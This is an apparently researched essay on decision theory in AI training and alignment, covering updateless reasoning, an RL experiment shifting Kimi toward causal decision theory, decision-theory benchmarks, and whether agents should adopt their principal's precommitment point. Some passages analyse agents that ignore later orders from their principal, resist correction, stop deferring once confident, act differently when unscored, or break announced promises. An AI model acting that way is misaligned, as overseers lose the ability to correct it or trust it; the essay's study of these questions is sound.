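*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent whose only goal is a high score from an overseer. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much good each act has done. This is a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

The agent and the overseer can follow different decision theories. The agent uses its theory to work out which act will score highest. If R is the score and a the act, an EDT agent maximises E[R | a] and a CDT agent maximises E[R | do(a)]. The overseer uses her own to estimate the value U of what the agent did. If o is what she observes of the world, an EDT overseer gives a score of E[U | a, o] and a CDT overseer gives E[U | do(a), o].

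Which decision theory governs the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with. The agent's score is then that amount, whichever formula she uses. A CDT agent reasons that taking both boxes will add 1,000 to its score, so it takes both. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 from taking one box and 101,000 from taking two, so it takes one.

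Now suppose the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't see, so she must score the agent on its act alone. If she uses EDT, she scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. If she uses CDT, she assigns the opaque box the same chance of being full whichever act the agent chose, so she scores two-boxing 1,000 higher. The agent's act now determines its score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose whichever act she scores higher.

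| Agent | Overseer | She sees the money | She sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | both boxes | one box |
| EDT | CDT | one box | both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | one box | one box |

A causal theorist agrees that an agent that took one box has probably made a million, so the accurate score for one-boxing is the high one. But if she can see only the act and scores it accurately, she trains the agent to one-box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to two-box, she has to give scores she believes are wrong.

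Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants the overseer's theory to govern the agent's choices should have the overseer score each act before seeing how things turned out. The scores will then be less accurate, which may slow learning.

He sets aside the difference between choosing acts and choosing policies, but a similar argument applies to it. Suppose an overseer sees only that an agent paid Omega on tails. If she judges from what she now knows, she scores paying at −100 and refusing at 0. If she judges from before the toss, she scores paying at 4,950. Even a fully updateful agent will pay to get that score, so it behaves as if it shared her precommitment point. It may stop paying when it thinks nobody is scoring it.

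If the overseer instead just counts the money as it comes in, her standpoint has no effect on the scores. What the agent learns then depends on the algorithm.

### Credit for acts and credit for policies

Suppose a trainer runs the counterfactual mugging thousands of times, with a new coin toss in each episode. The agent's policy is to pay with probability q when it hears "tails". Omega reads q from the agent's code and, on heads, awards $10,000 with probability q. The average return per episode is

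J(q) = 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × q × $100 = $4,950q

One way to train the agent is to make many variants, run each for a while and keep the ones that earn the most. A variant with q = 0.9 averages $4,455 and one with q = 0.1 averages $495, so selection pushes q towards 1. The trainer ends up with an agent that pays, even if she would refuse to pay Omega herself and doesn't know what updatelessness is.

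Most reinforcement learning gives credit to individual acts. The algorithm makes an act more likely if the rewards that follow it are better than usual, and less likely if they are worse. On tails, the agent loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. On heads, nobody asks the agent for anything, so it performs no act that could get credit for the $10,000. Paying is therefore always followed by a loss, so q falls towards zero and the average return falls with it.

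The slope of J combines a gain of $5,000 per unit of q from Omega's awards with a loss of $50 per unit from the agent's own payments. Standard methods estimate only the loss, because they treat everything except the agent's own acts as fixed while they adjust the policy.

Small changes to the set-up can reverse this. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by running the agent and telling it "tails", and the trainer counts that run as one of the agent's acts. Paying in the simulation then earns $10,000, so training takes into account both this gain and the loss from paying when the coin really lands tails, and it favours paying. The case is much like that of the CDT agent that pays because it might be inside Omega's simulation, except that here the trainer decides whether the simulation counts.

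Suppose instead that Omega can't read code and predicts what the agent will do from whether it paid in earlier rounds. If all the rounds belong to one training episode, each payment leads to larger rewards later, so the training algorithm reinforces paying. But the agent may learn to pay only when somebody is keeping a record, which an updateful agent would also do out of ordinary prudence.

### Environments that respond to a policy

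The mugging is an extreme case, but other people often respond to what they expect an AI system to do. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, and the car learns that careful driving is worth the extra time because it prevents accidents. But once a careful model is common and well known, other drivers start to cut in front of it, which makes its journeys longer and less safe than the car had learned to expect. The random daily choices didn't reveal this because other drivers were responding to the car's general policy, which stayed the same from day to day.

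Bell and colleagues analyse agents that estimate the reward that follows each act in each state, and come to prefer the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act the agent takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, and puts 10 in that box with probability p. The other box always holds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, while an agent that always takes both earns 5. But whatever p is, taking both earns 5 more, so the learner can only settle on taking both.

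A learner that explores too little can get stuck on one-boxing because it never finds out what taking both boxes would pay. Similarly, an agent that starts out always paying Omega and never tries refusing might keep paying.

In some problems, the learner has no policy it can settle on. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects to find the traveller. The best policy is to choose between the cities at random with equal chances. A learner that takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional exploration, can't settle on that policy. But in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some learners do find the best policy, which is to mix the three moves evenly.

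The two-boxing result depends on a predictor that responds to the policy rather than the particular act. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't evade prediction by randomising, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. The agent learns to take one box, as an EDT agent would, because one-boxing usually comes with the million.

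A better predictor makes no such difference in the mugging. These learners estimate a separate value for each act in each state, which amounts to E[U | x, a], the quantity an updateful agent maximises. When the state is "tails", $10,000 never follows a payment, however good Omega is at prediction. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees a full box always gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. So a learner of this type is updateful whether its choices in the original Newcomb's problem look causal or evidential, and this method would produce an updateful agent even if the trainer were updateless herself.

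That conclusion holds most clearly for a learner that starts with no views and treats each state separately. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about promises, predictors and decision theory before reward training begins, and what it learns in one situation can affect its behaviour in others.

### Training a language model against its copies

Researchers tested this in 2026 with Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes their 32 prompts, each of which presented a single prisoner's dilemma against another copy of the model reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each keep the standard price or cut it. Each gets 1 point if both keep it and 0 if both cut it. If only one cuts it, that stallholder gets 2 points and the other loses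 1. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation.

At each of 70 training steps, the researchers sampled 16 answers to every prompt. They scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperates. A cooperator then averages (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.8, a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the whole group averages 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more common, although everyone does worse as it spreads. One commenter noted that the average reward fell from 0.95 to 0.001.

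In the stallholder case, Kimi at first reasoned that its copy would do whatever it did, so it should hold its price. The researchers wanted to know whether training that discouraged this conclusion would also change Kimi's views on decision theory in general.

When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) after training as before, over 1,000 samples. Kimi also answered the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. On 24 of them, its answer moved from one that only evidential decision theory (EDT) supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18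 of 20 afterwards.

The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They simplified the environment and chose a set-up in which the effect would be easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train their products on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more realistic settings, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more training. Developers might also find it easy to override the effect by training for the decision theory they want.

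The experiment doesn't test the precommitment point directly, because the standpoint makes no difference in a twin dilemma. But before training, when Kimi preferred something other than CDT, it usually named FDT, UDT or a similar theory, and seldom EDT. So its shift towards CDT was probably in large part a shift away from updateless theories, although the training neither rewarded nor punished updatelessness.

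Commenters on the experiment disagreed about whether falling scores meant the training method was broken. One argued that falling scores were to be expected, since the same training would teach a model to take both boxes in a Newcomb's problem like the one Bell and colleagues used. All the answers in a group come from the same model and so share the same probability of one-boxing. The algorithm compares only the acts, and two-boxing always earns slightly more.

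Another commenter was inclined to describe this as EDT with full knowledge of its own policy. An EDT agent that knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate learns nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it defects too. The training is the same whichever description is right.

Evolution strategies are an existing alternative. They make small random changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and reinforce the changes that score well. The variants differ in p, so the ones more inclined to take one box can earn more. A commenter thought that this method would also teach a model to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which an updateful EDT agent won't do. Evolution strategies select between whole policies, which is the kind of selection that favoured paying Omega.

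A trainer who only wants copies to cooperate can more simply reward them for their combined score. Cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives its copy 2, so it raises the total by 1 whatever the copy does. Even a CDT agent cooperates under that rule. It has learned to value the team's score, but it may still refuse to pay Omega.

The commenters also discussed which decision theory commercial training is likely to produce. One expected that companies will have no incentive to go beyond son-of-CDT, the agent that a CDT agent would build. Another replied that if a company rewards its models for cooperating with their copies, it will strengthen the reasons for cooperating that the models already know, which come from EDT, FDT and UDT. This commenter therefore thought son-of-CDT unlikely by comparison.

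One commenter replied that a model could easily learn to think about each problem from its developer's perspective. That would be the closest thing to receiving the principal's precommitment point through training. The commenter added that current models increasingly think about what their developer would score highly. A model that reasons this way will agree with its developer's standpoint as long as she scores acts from that standpoint. If she scores only results, it will refuse to pay Omega, even if she would want it to pay.

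### What models say about decision theory

Most of the evidence about current models comes from asking them questions. Researchers at Redwood Research created DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Random guessing would get 40% of these right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box.

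The capability questions have become easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. Oesterheld and colleagues had earlier reported that models that do better on these questions also tend to reject CDT, and Anthropic later found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's developers have since found that the correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's, and they don't know why.

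*Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models in Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 answers from 15 models on 64 problems and also found that the models favoured EDT, doing so 84% of the time. The models were much better at working out what EDT recommends (94% correct) than what CDT recommends (49%), so some of the apparent preference may be a failure to apply CDT properly. This explanation is less likely for a model such as Fable 5, which makes very few mistakes on DTBench.

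When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory, each chose FDT in all 100 samples. Fable often added that it prefers this whole family of theories, which includes UDT. If we take these answers at face value, both models endorse updateless choice.

There are reasons not to take it entirely at face value. A commenter argued that models give the answer the user seems to want, and that people who know enough to ask about FDT usually like it. Kimi's answers also depended heavily on wording. After training, it nearly always called cooperation with a twin irrational. But when the researchers asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, and its reasoning mostly concluded that cooperation is rational.

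Published results for newer models are patchy. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 includes an evaluation of decision theory, but the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists none among its contents.

DTBench provides little evidence about whether a model is updateless. Its attitude questions mainly separate CDT from EDT, and EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of them. A model that always chooses EDT's answer could follow updateful EDT and refuse to pay Omega, or it could be updateless and pay.

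Emery Cooper, one of the developers, reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, updateful EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommend the same answer, so the model's disagreement can't have come from updatelessness. Updateful EDT differs from the updateless theories on only 2 of the questions, far too few to draw conclusions from.

Cooper left out another group of questions because they mix decision theory with other issues. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will produce an agent that leans towards CDT, and the model must say whether the assistant is obliged to warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but it may only reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties to its user.

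The developers said in 2024 that they hoped to add questions on updatelessness. In the comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, one of them wrote that they still want to, but that it isn't a priority for now. The new questions would probably cover only empirical updatelessness, in which an agent sets aside what it has observed but not what it has calculated. No other published test appears to have measured updatelessness since.

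### What models do

A model can endorse FDT in conversation and choose differently when it has something to gain. The researcher Alex Mallen has argued that models that seek reward within each training episode are likely to act according to CDT. Yet capable models say they prefer other theories. One of DTBench's developers took this stated preference as a sign that companies don't yet do much of the multi-agent training that would push models towards CDT. Another commenter predicted that the best models' choices in real decision environments would match what they say.

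Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 60% to 80%.

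The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and sometimes reasoned that it had no control over the other player's decision, as a CDT agent would. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (in 70% of samples) and never at 100%.

The models that cooperated mostly said they did so for their own benefit, and their reasoning mentioned the two players thinking alike more often as the similarity score rose. But some may have been responding to the mention of similarity more than to how similar the players actually were. Three models cooperated to some extent when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a score existed but was unavailable, and in later tests, Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Neither these games nor the Kimi experiment can distinguish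 an updateful EDT agent from an updateless one.

Keeping a promise looks closer to updatelessness, since the hitchhiker has to pay after she has got what she wanted. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models in six standard games where each player publicly announces a move and can then privately make a different one. The models departed from their announced moves in about 57% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

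This is a poor measure of updatelessness, however. Some of the departures helped the other players, and others made everyone better off. These were also ordinary one-shot games in which no one, unlike the hitchhiker's driver, examined the model to see whether it would keep its word. An updateless agent could break its promise in such a game if being an agent that keeps promises would have gained it nothing.

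To measure updatelessness, a tester would have to compare what a model would commit itself to before an observation with what it does afterwards. To find the model's precommitment point, the tester would also have to vary when the relevant fact became available. In the mugging, one coin could have landed while the developers were collecting training data, so that the model learned the result in training, while the result of another coin appeared only in the model's prompt. A model that refused to pay over the first coin but paid over the second would be treating what it learned in training as settled, like an agent that is updateless from the moment its designer builds it. A model that paid over both would be judging from an earlier standpoint, and a model that refused over both would be updateful.

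The payment would also have to take away something the model was actually pursuing, such as points towards its task. If the model only says that it would hand over an imaginary $100, the tester has only another stated view.

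## Whether an agent should share its principal's precommitment point

A developer who could measure a model's precommitment point would still have to decide where it should be. The agent could judge from its principal's standpoint. It could judge from an earlier standpoint than she would, for the sake of the expected gains. Or it could start from a provisional standpoint and defer to people as they learn more. Few people have written about this choice directly, and most of the arguments come from blog posts and their comments.

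### Matching the principal

The fullest case for matching the principal's precommitment point is Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018, originally titled *Policy Approval*). Demski argues that an AI that knows exactly what its principal values may still fail to do what she would want, because it pursues her values using its own beliefs. He would rather it chose the policy with the highest expected value according to her probabilities.

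He gives an example in the comments. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the money, and $10 otherwise. The AI has more computing power than Omega, but Omega predicts it well by using a stronger logic. The AI's prior includes a proof of what Omega does, so the AI treats the amount as fixed, takes all of it and gets $10. Its principal doesn't know the proof. By her probabilities, taking half is worth about $500 and taking everything about $10, so an AI that judges from her standpoint takes half.

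One commenter objected that a proof of Omega's prediction would also settle what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski replied that the AI might not notice this if Omega reasons from different axioms. Removing the proof from the prior would help, but an AI with too little in its prior can't understand the problem. He concluded that "the correct prior to be updateless with respect to is the human one".

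A matching agent can still use knowledge its principal lacks. If it knows the winning lottery numbers and she trusts its judgement about lotteries, it buys the ticket, because she favours a policy of buying whenever it is sure. If she thinks it is deluded about lotteries, it doesn't buy, even when it is right. The commenter thought it should buy anyway, but Demski didn't want an AI to act in ways that people have good reason to consider unreliable.

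Demski also applied this idea to how far back an agent should go. Replying to Ngo under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he said it seemed better in principle to "respect human intuitions about which things to be updateless about". An AI that ignores too much of what it knows when choosing can give control of itself to beings its principal doesn't think exist, while one that ignores too little can miss "superrational" cooperation, in which similar reasoners in distant places cooperate because they expect to reach the same decision.

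An agent that leaves out too much can lose what its principal already has. Suppose its starting point gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a world that she has ruled out, where powerful beings reward agents for serving them in her world. If the agent values the reward at 2,000 times everything she owns, it will hand over everything she owns for an expected return of twice as much, while she expects no return because she has ruled that world out. An agent that leaves out too little never makes this deal, so it keeps what she has but forgoes whatever distant agents would have done for her.

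An agent that matches its principal's standpoint must also match it as of a particular time. An updateful principal may build an agent that pays Omega even though she would refuse to pay in its place. A matching agent therefore has to judge its choices from the information she had when she chose its design, not the information she would have in its place.

### Going further back

Nobody seems to have argued explicitly that an AI should be more updateless than its principal, but some arguments lend the idea some support. One comes from *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to common objections. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents that decide much as we do. When we help agents with other values, that is evidence that some of them are promoting our values. But this connection can break if a distant superintelligence already knows what we did, because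 its choices can then no longer influence ours. The connection might be restored if the superintelligence judged its choices from the standpoint it had before it learned what we did.

The paper reports some guesses about how much the idea matters. Oesterheld, who developed it, thinks acting on it is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of like-minded agents he can influence this way, by between 1.5 and 5. Christiano estimated that working out what the idea recommends and getting that implemented would be worth 5–10% as much as solving alignment, though he later thought some of the figures behind this were too low. The paper also mentions unpublished arguments that distant agents' options differ too much for the idea to matter. None of these is an estimate of how much of the gain depends on an AI choosing an earlier precommitment point than its principal's.

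Another argument depends on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a commenter on *Policy Alignment* would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they instead measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps the AI should learn that person's prior. On the objective view, an AI could be right to keep giving weight to a branch that its principal had wrongly dismissed.

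However, the gains are expected gains only from the earlier standpoint. By the principal's own reckoning, she loses money whenever the agent pays for a branch she knows didn't occur, as the agent with the blank prior did. To persuade her, someone who defends the earlier standpoint has to show either that hers is mistaken or that she would endorse the earlier one on reflection.

### Deferring to people as they learn

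In his 2024 defence of open-mindedness, Demski imagines designers who know the human utility function and how to build a UDT agent, and only need to supply a prior. A very broad prior would make the agent sacrifice things for worlds the designers don't believe in, while a very well-informed one would rule out trades they would endorse. They should therefore use their own prior, but they can't write it down, so the agent has to learn it.

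The agent can't be updateless about which prior its principal has. Suppose it considers two candidates equally likely, one that assigns Lizard World a probability of zero and one that assigns it one half. On Earth, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950. The lizards give $20,000 to any agent that would refuse on Earth whatever it learned about its principal's prior. If the agent averages the candidates, Lizard World gets a probability of one quarter, so always refusing is worth $5,000 and always paying about $3,712. The agent therefore refuses, even after discovering that its principal's prior gives Lizard World no chance. It would pay if it learned its principal's prior first and only then applied UDT.

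Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. An open-minded agent already defers to a later, more aware version of itself. To apply this to alignment, the agent would also have to defer to its principal's discoveries. Macé and colleagues leave open how to set a prior in each state of awareness, and what to do if the agent discovers a better principle for setting priors. An agent that deferred to people would need answers to both questions.

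In a comment on *Goal Alignment Is Robust to the Sharp Left Turn*, Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, suggests another way to limit how far back an agent goes. An ordinary optimiser has its goal built in, so it can set aside all its evidence and still know what it wants. A corrigible agent has to learn its goal from the world, including the people in it. The less evidence it uses, the less it knows about its goal, and different evidence would give it different goals.

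Nesov therefore compares a corrigible updateless agent to a coalition, in which a less informed version of the agent works out a compromise between the more informed versions it might become. For example, an assistant may not yet know whether its principal wants a garden or a workshop. If workshops are cheap in the world where she wants a garden, and gardens are cheap in the world where she wants a workshop, the compromise might be to build whichever is cheap. She would then get the one she doesn't want. Nesov suggests that a better-informed version could leave the coalition by ignoring the less informed one.

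He doesn't specify when it should leave. If it leaves whenever the compromise is bad for its own branch, it will refuse Omega on hearing "tails", and Omega will have foreseen this. The suggestion offers a natural place for a limit, but designers would still have to set the limit.

### Whether people have a standpoint to copy

Replying to the comment *What about calling it "policy alignment" in analogy with "value alignment"?* on his 2018 post, Demski says he accepts his own proposal only as far as he accepts UDT, "which is not entirely". He is unsure whether a person's prior contains anything worth locking in forever. But he points out that a person who knows she is confused expects good arguments to change her mind. The best policy by her present prior may therefore be for the AI to look for such arguments and act on them, which would make matching look much like deferring.

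Choices alone may not reveal a unique prior either. Roughly speaking, if one person thinks heads is twice as likely as another does, but cares half as much about what happens if the coin lands heads, the two will make the same choices. Demski cites a theorem showing that part of a person's preferences can be shifted between probability and value in this way. He takes this as a reason for the AI to judge whole policies as its principal would, without separating probability from value. A commenter thought the two must differ, since new information changes probabilities but ideally not values.

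People's reactions to muggings also vary. Demski expected his weekly mugging to give many readers doubts, but several commenters saw no problem with paying. One would pay if the mugging depended on any single coin flip, but leaned towards never paying if it depended on a digit of pi. Elsewhere, one person doubted that people can be even weakly updateless, since they can't access their own source code. Another replied that people needn't be updateless themselves, because they could consult a separate program that maps out the possibilities and advises them.

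People do leave definite instructions on some points. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, the alignment researcher Kosoy promises that any future superintelligence aligned with her will fairly compensate those who helped bring about AI outcomes she favours. By then they will already have helped, so an updateful agent that cared only about consequences from then on would have no reason to compensate them.

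A survey of how people respond to the mugging could help, though nobody seems to have done one. If people who understood the mugging gave the same answers regardless of its wording, matching would be practical and there would be less reason to defer. If their answers changed with the wording, a matching agent would have little to copy. Someone who wants the agent to go further back might reconsider if people became less willing to pay the longer they thought about it, but someone who believes in an objectively correct prior would need a philosophical argument instead. Language models' answers about decision theory can't replace such a survey, since they may only reflect what users seem to want.

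### Principals who change their minds or disagree

Suppose that on Monday a principal builds an agent that will pay Omega $100 of her money if Omega's coin lands tails. On Tuesday Omega reads the agent's code and tosses the coin, which lands tails, and the principal tells the agent not to pay. If the agent obeys such orders and she gives them with probability s, it pays only with probability 1 − s. Omega foresees this, so on Monday the agent is worth (1 − s) × $4,950 to her, which is nothing if she is certain to give the order.

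So on Monday she has a reason to want an agent that will ignore her on Tuesday, which is hard to reconcile with corrigibility. An open-minded agent could partly solve this problem by listening when she has thought of a new possibility and ignoring her when she has only learned how the coin landed. It keeps the $4,950 if it can tell these cases apart and nobody can profit by suggesting new possibilities to her.

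Principals change over centuries. One commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust to the Sharp Left Turn* wrote that people from 500 years ago, who burned cats for entertainment, would have made a mess of the galaxy by his standards, as he would by theirs. Another thought they would change their minds after enough reflection, and would be content with fake cats if they still wanted to torture cats at all. A third thought most such differences were over how to get things that nearly everyone wants, such as safety and prosperity. The commenters were discussing values, but a standpoint from before people changed their minds also leaves out their reasons for changing them. If the second and third commenters are right, it matters less whose standpoint an agent copies, as long as it allows for reflection.

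Principals who disagree at the same time present a different problem. Suppose Ann and Ben own an agent jointly and want only money. Ann knows that Omega's coin landed tails, and Ben doesn't. By her probabilities the agent should refuse, and by his it should pay. If both are updateful, they will agree to refuse once Ann tells Ben how the coin landed, but if Ben is updateless, he will still want the agent to pay.

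The literature is thinnest on what an agent should do when its principals have different precommitment points, and nobody appears to have worked out an answer. Someone replying to Soto came closest to a proposal by suggesting that joint policies be scored with a social choice rule (a method for combining different parties' preferences). This could work if everyone agreed beforehand on how to settle conflicts, but Soto had seen no convincing argument that even superintelligences would agree on this. Nesov's coalition has a similar structure, but its members are possible versions of one agent.

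Someone who favours matching should become more open to deferring if principals often revise their instructions because they have understood something new, but it counts against deferring if most revisions come from people who have just learned that they lost a bet. If disputes like Ann and Ben's disappeared at an earlier standpoint, that would be an argument for going back to it, but the argument would fail if the parties' earliest priors differed just as much.

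### Possibilities the principal has ruled out

Sometimes the agent knows more than its principal. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* argued that an AI that knows the digit of pi shouldn't pay Omega, and should stop Omega from mugging its principal if it can see that she will lose. Demski answered that this depends on the prior, because paying makes sense only if Omega is uncertain about the digit and the prior leaves it uncertain too. The answer can therefore depend on whether one uses the AI's prior or its principal's. An agent that shares its principal's precommitment point may act on a possibility that she hasn't ruled out, even though the agent knows it is false.

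The agent may give away control in the opposite case, where the principal has ruled something out and the agent hasn't. Kosoy suggests that designers might in principle give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes the hypothesis that it is in a simulation, but thinks this could be very difficult in practice.

The principal could also be wrong. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (2026) predicts that AI may find evidence about distant trading partners in what now looks like noise, and that people may have only a short time to influence how AI systems reason about such trades. Its commenters were sceptical. One guessed that beings who wanted any particular favour would make up less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities, and that about half of those beings might do something bad in return. Another compared the problem to Pascal's wager, in which rival gods demand incompatible things.

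If the demands of imaginary beings cancel out, an earlier precommitment point is safer than Demski fears, but it also gains the agent less from distant trades. Using an earlier point would still matter when a predictor like Omega is known to exist.

A deferring agent would tell its principal about the possibility and let her decide. One of Demski's critics warned that if the AI's explanations change what she approves of, then the AI is aligned with something it can manipulate.

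The case for matching the principal's precommitment point would be weaker if we found that people often dismiss possibilities that turn out to be real. Finding a system that changed its behaviour to please beings nobody believes in would count strongly against using an earlier point than the principal's. Deferring would look worse if important offers usually came too quickly for the agent to consult anyone.

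### Which mistake people could undo

An agent that has given away control may be unable to get it back, and its designers may be unable to correct it. If it expects its policy to be beneficial as judged from its own standpoint, it also has a reason to resist correction. For this reason, a commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* was wary of irreversibly changing his values because of such a complex argument. He would have preferred a change that reversed itself if the argument proved confused, but he didn't think he could make one. Another commenter wanted to make AI good at philosophy first, and let it solve decision theory before it made any highly consequential decisions.

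Being too updateful at first may be easier to fix. One author raised the possibility that a civilisation could wait until it had succeeded at alignment, see that cooperating had been the right policy, and carry out its side retroactively. But this works only if the civilisation is willing to honour a policy it never adopted, and an updateful agent isn't. The same author thought it might be important for AI systems not to weaken their connection with distant agents before considering whether to cooperate with them, so waiting may also have a downside.

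The comparison depends on how often such opportunities arise. Suppose a principal has $10 million and sees a 1% chance that an agent with an earlier precommitment point will give it all away. That risk costs her $100,000 in expectation, about as much as she would gain from 20 muggings at $4,950 each. If she expects fewer, the cautious agent is better. Nobody knows how many such opportunities an AI will meet, and a good estimate could change minds on either side. So could a demonstration that people can recover lost cooperation later, or that they can reliably correct an agent whose precommitment point is too early.

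Deferring keeps both kinds of correction possible, but perhaps only for a while. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* discusses AI systems that let people correct them because they are unsure what people want. A corrigible AI would assume it was probably flawed and accept reprogramming, even 10,000 times if necessary. But an AI that defers only because it is uncertain may stop once it thinks it has learned what people value. Similarly, an agent confident about which precommitment point its principals would endorse might no longer treat their objections as evidence. To answer this worry, a defender of deferring would have to show that the agent would still accept correction after it had stopped expecting to learn from it.
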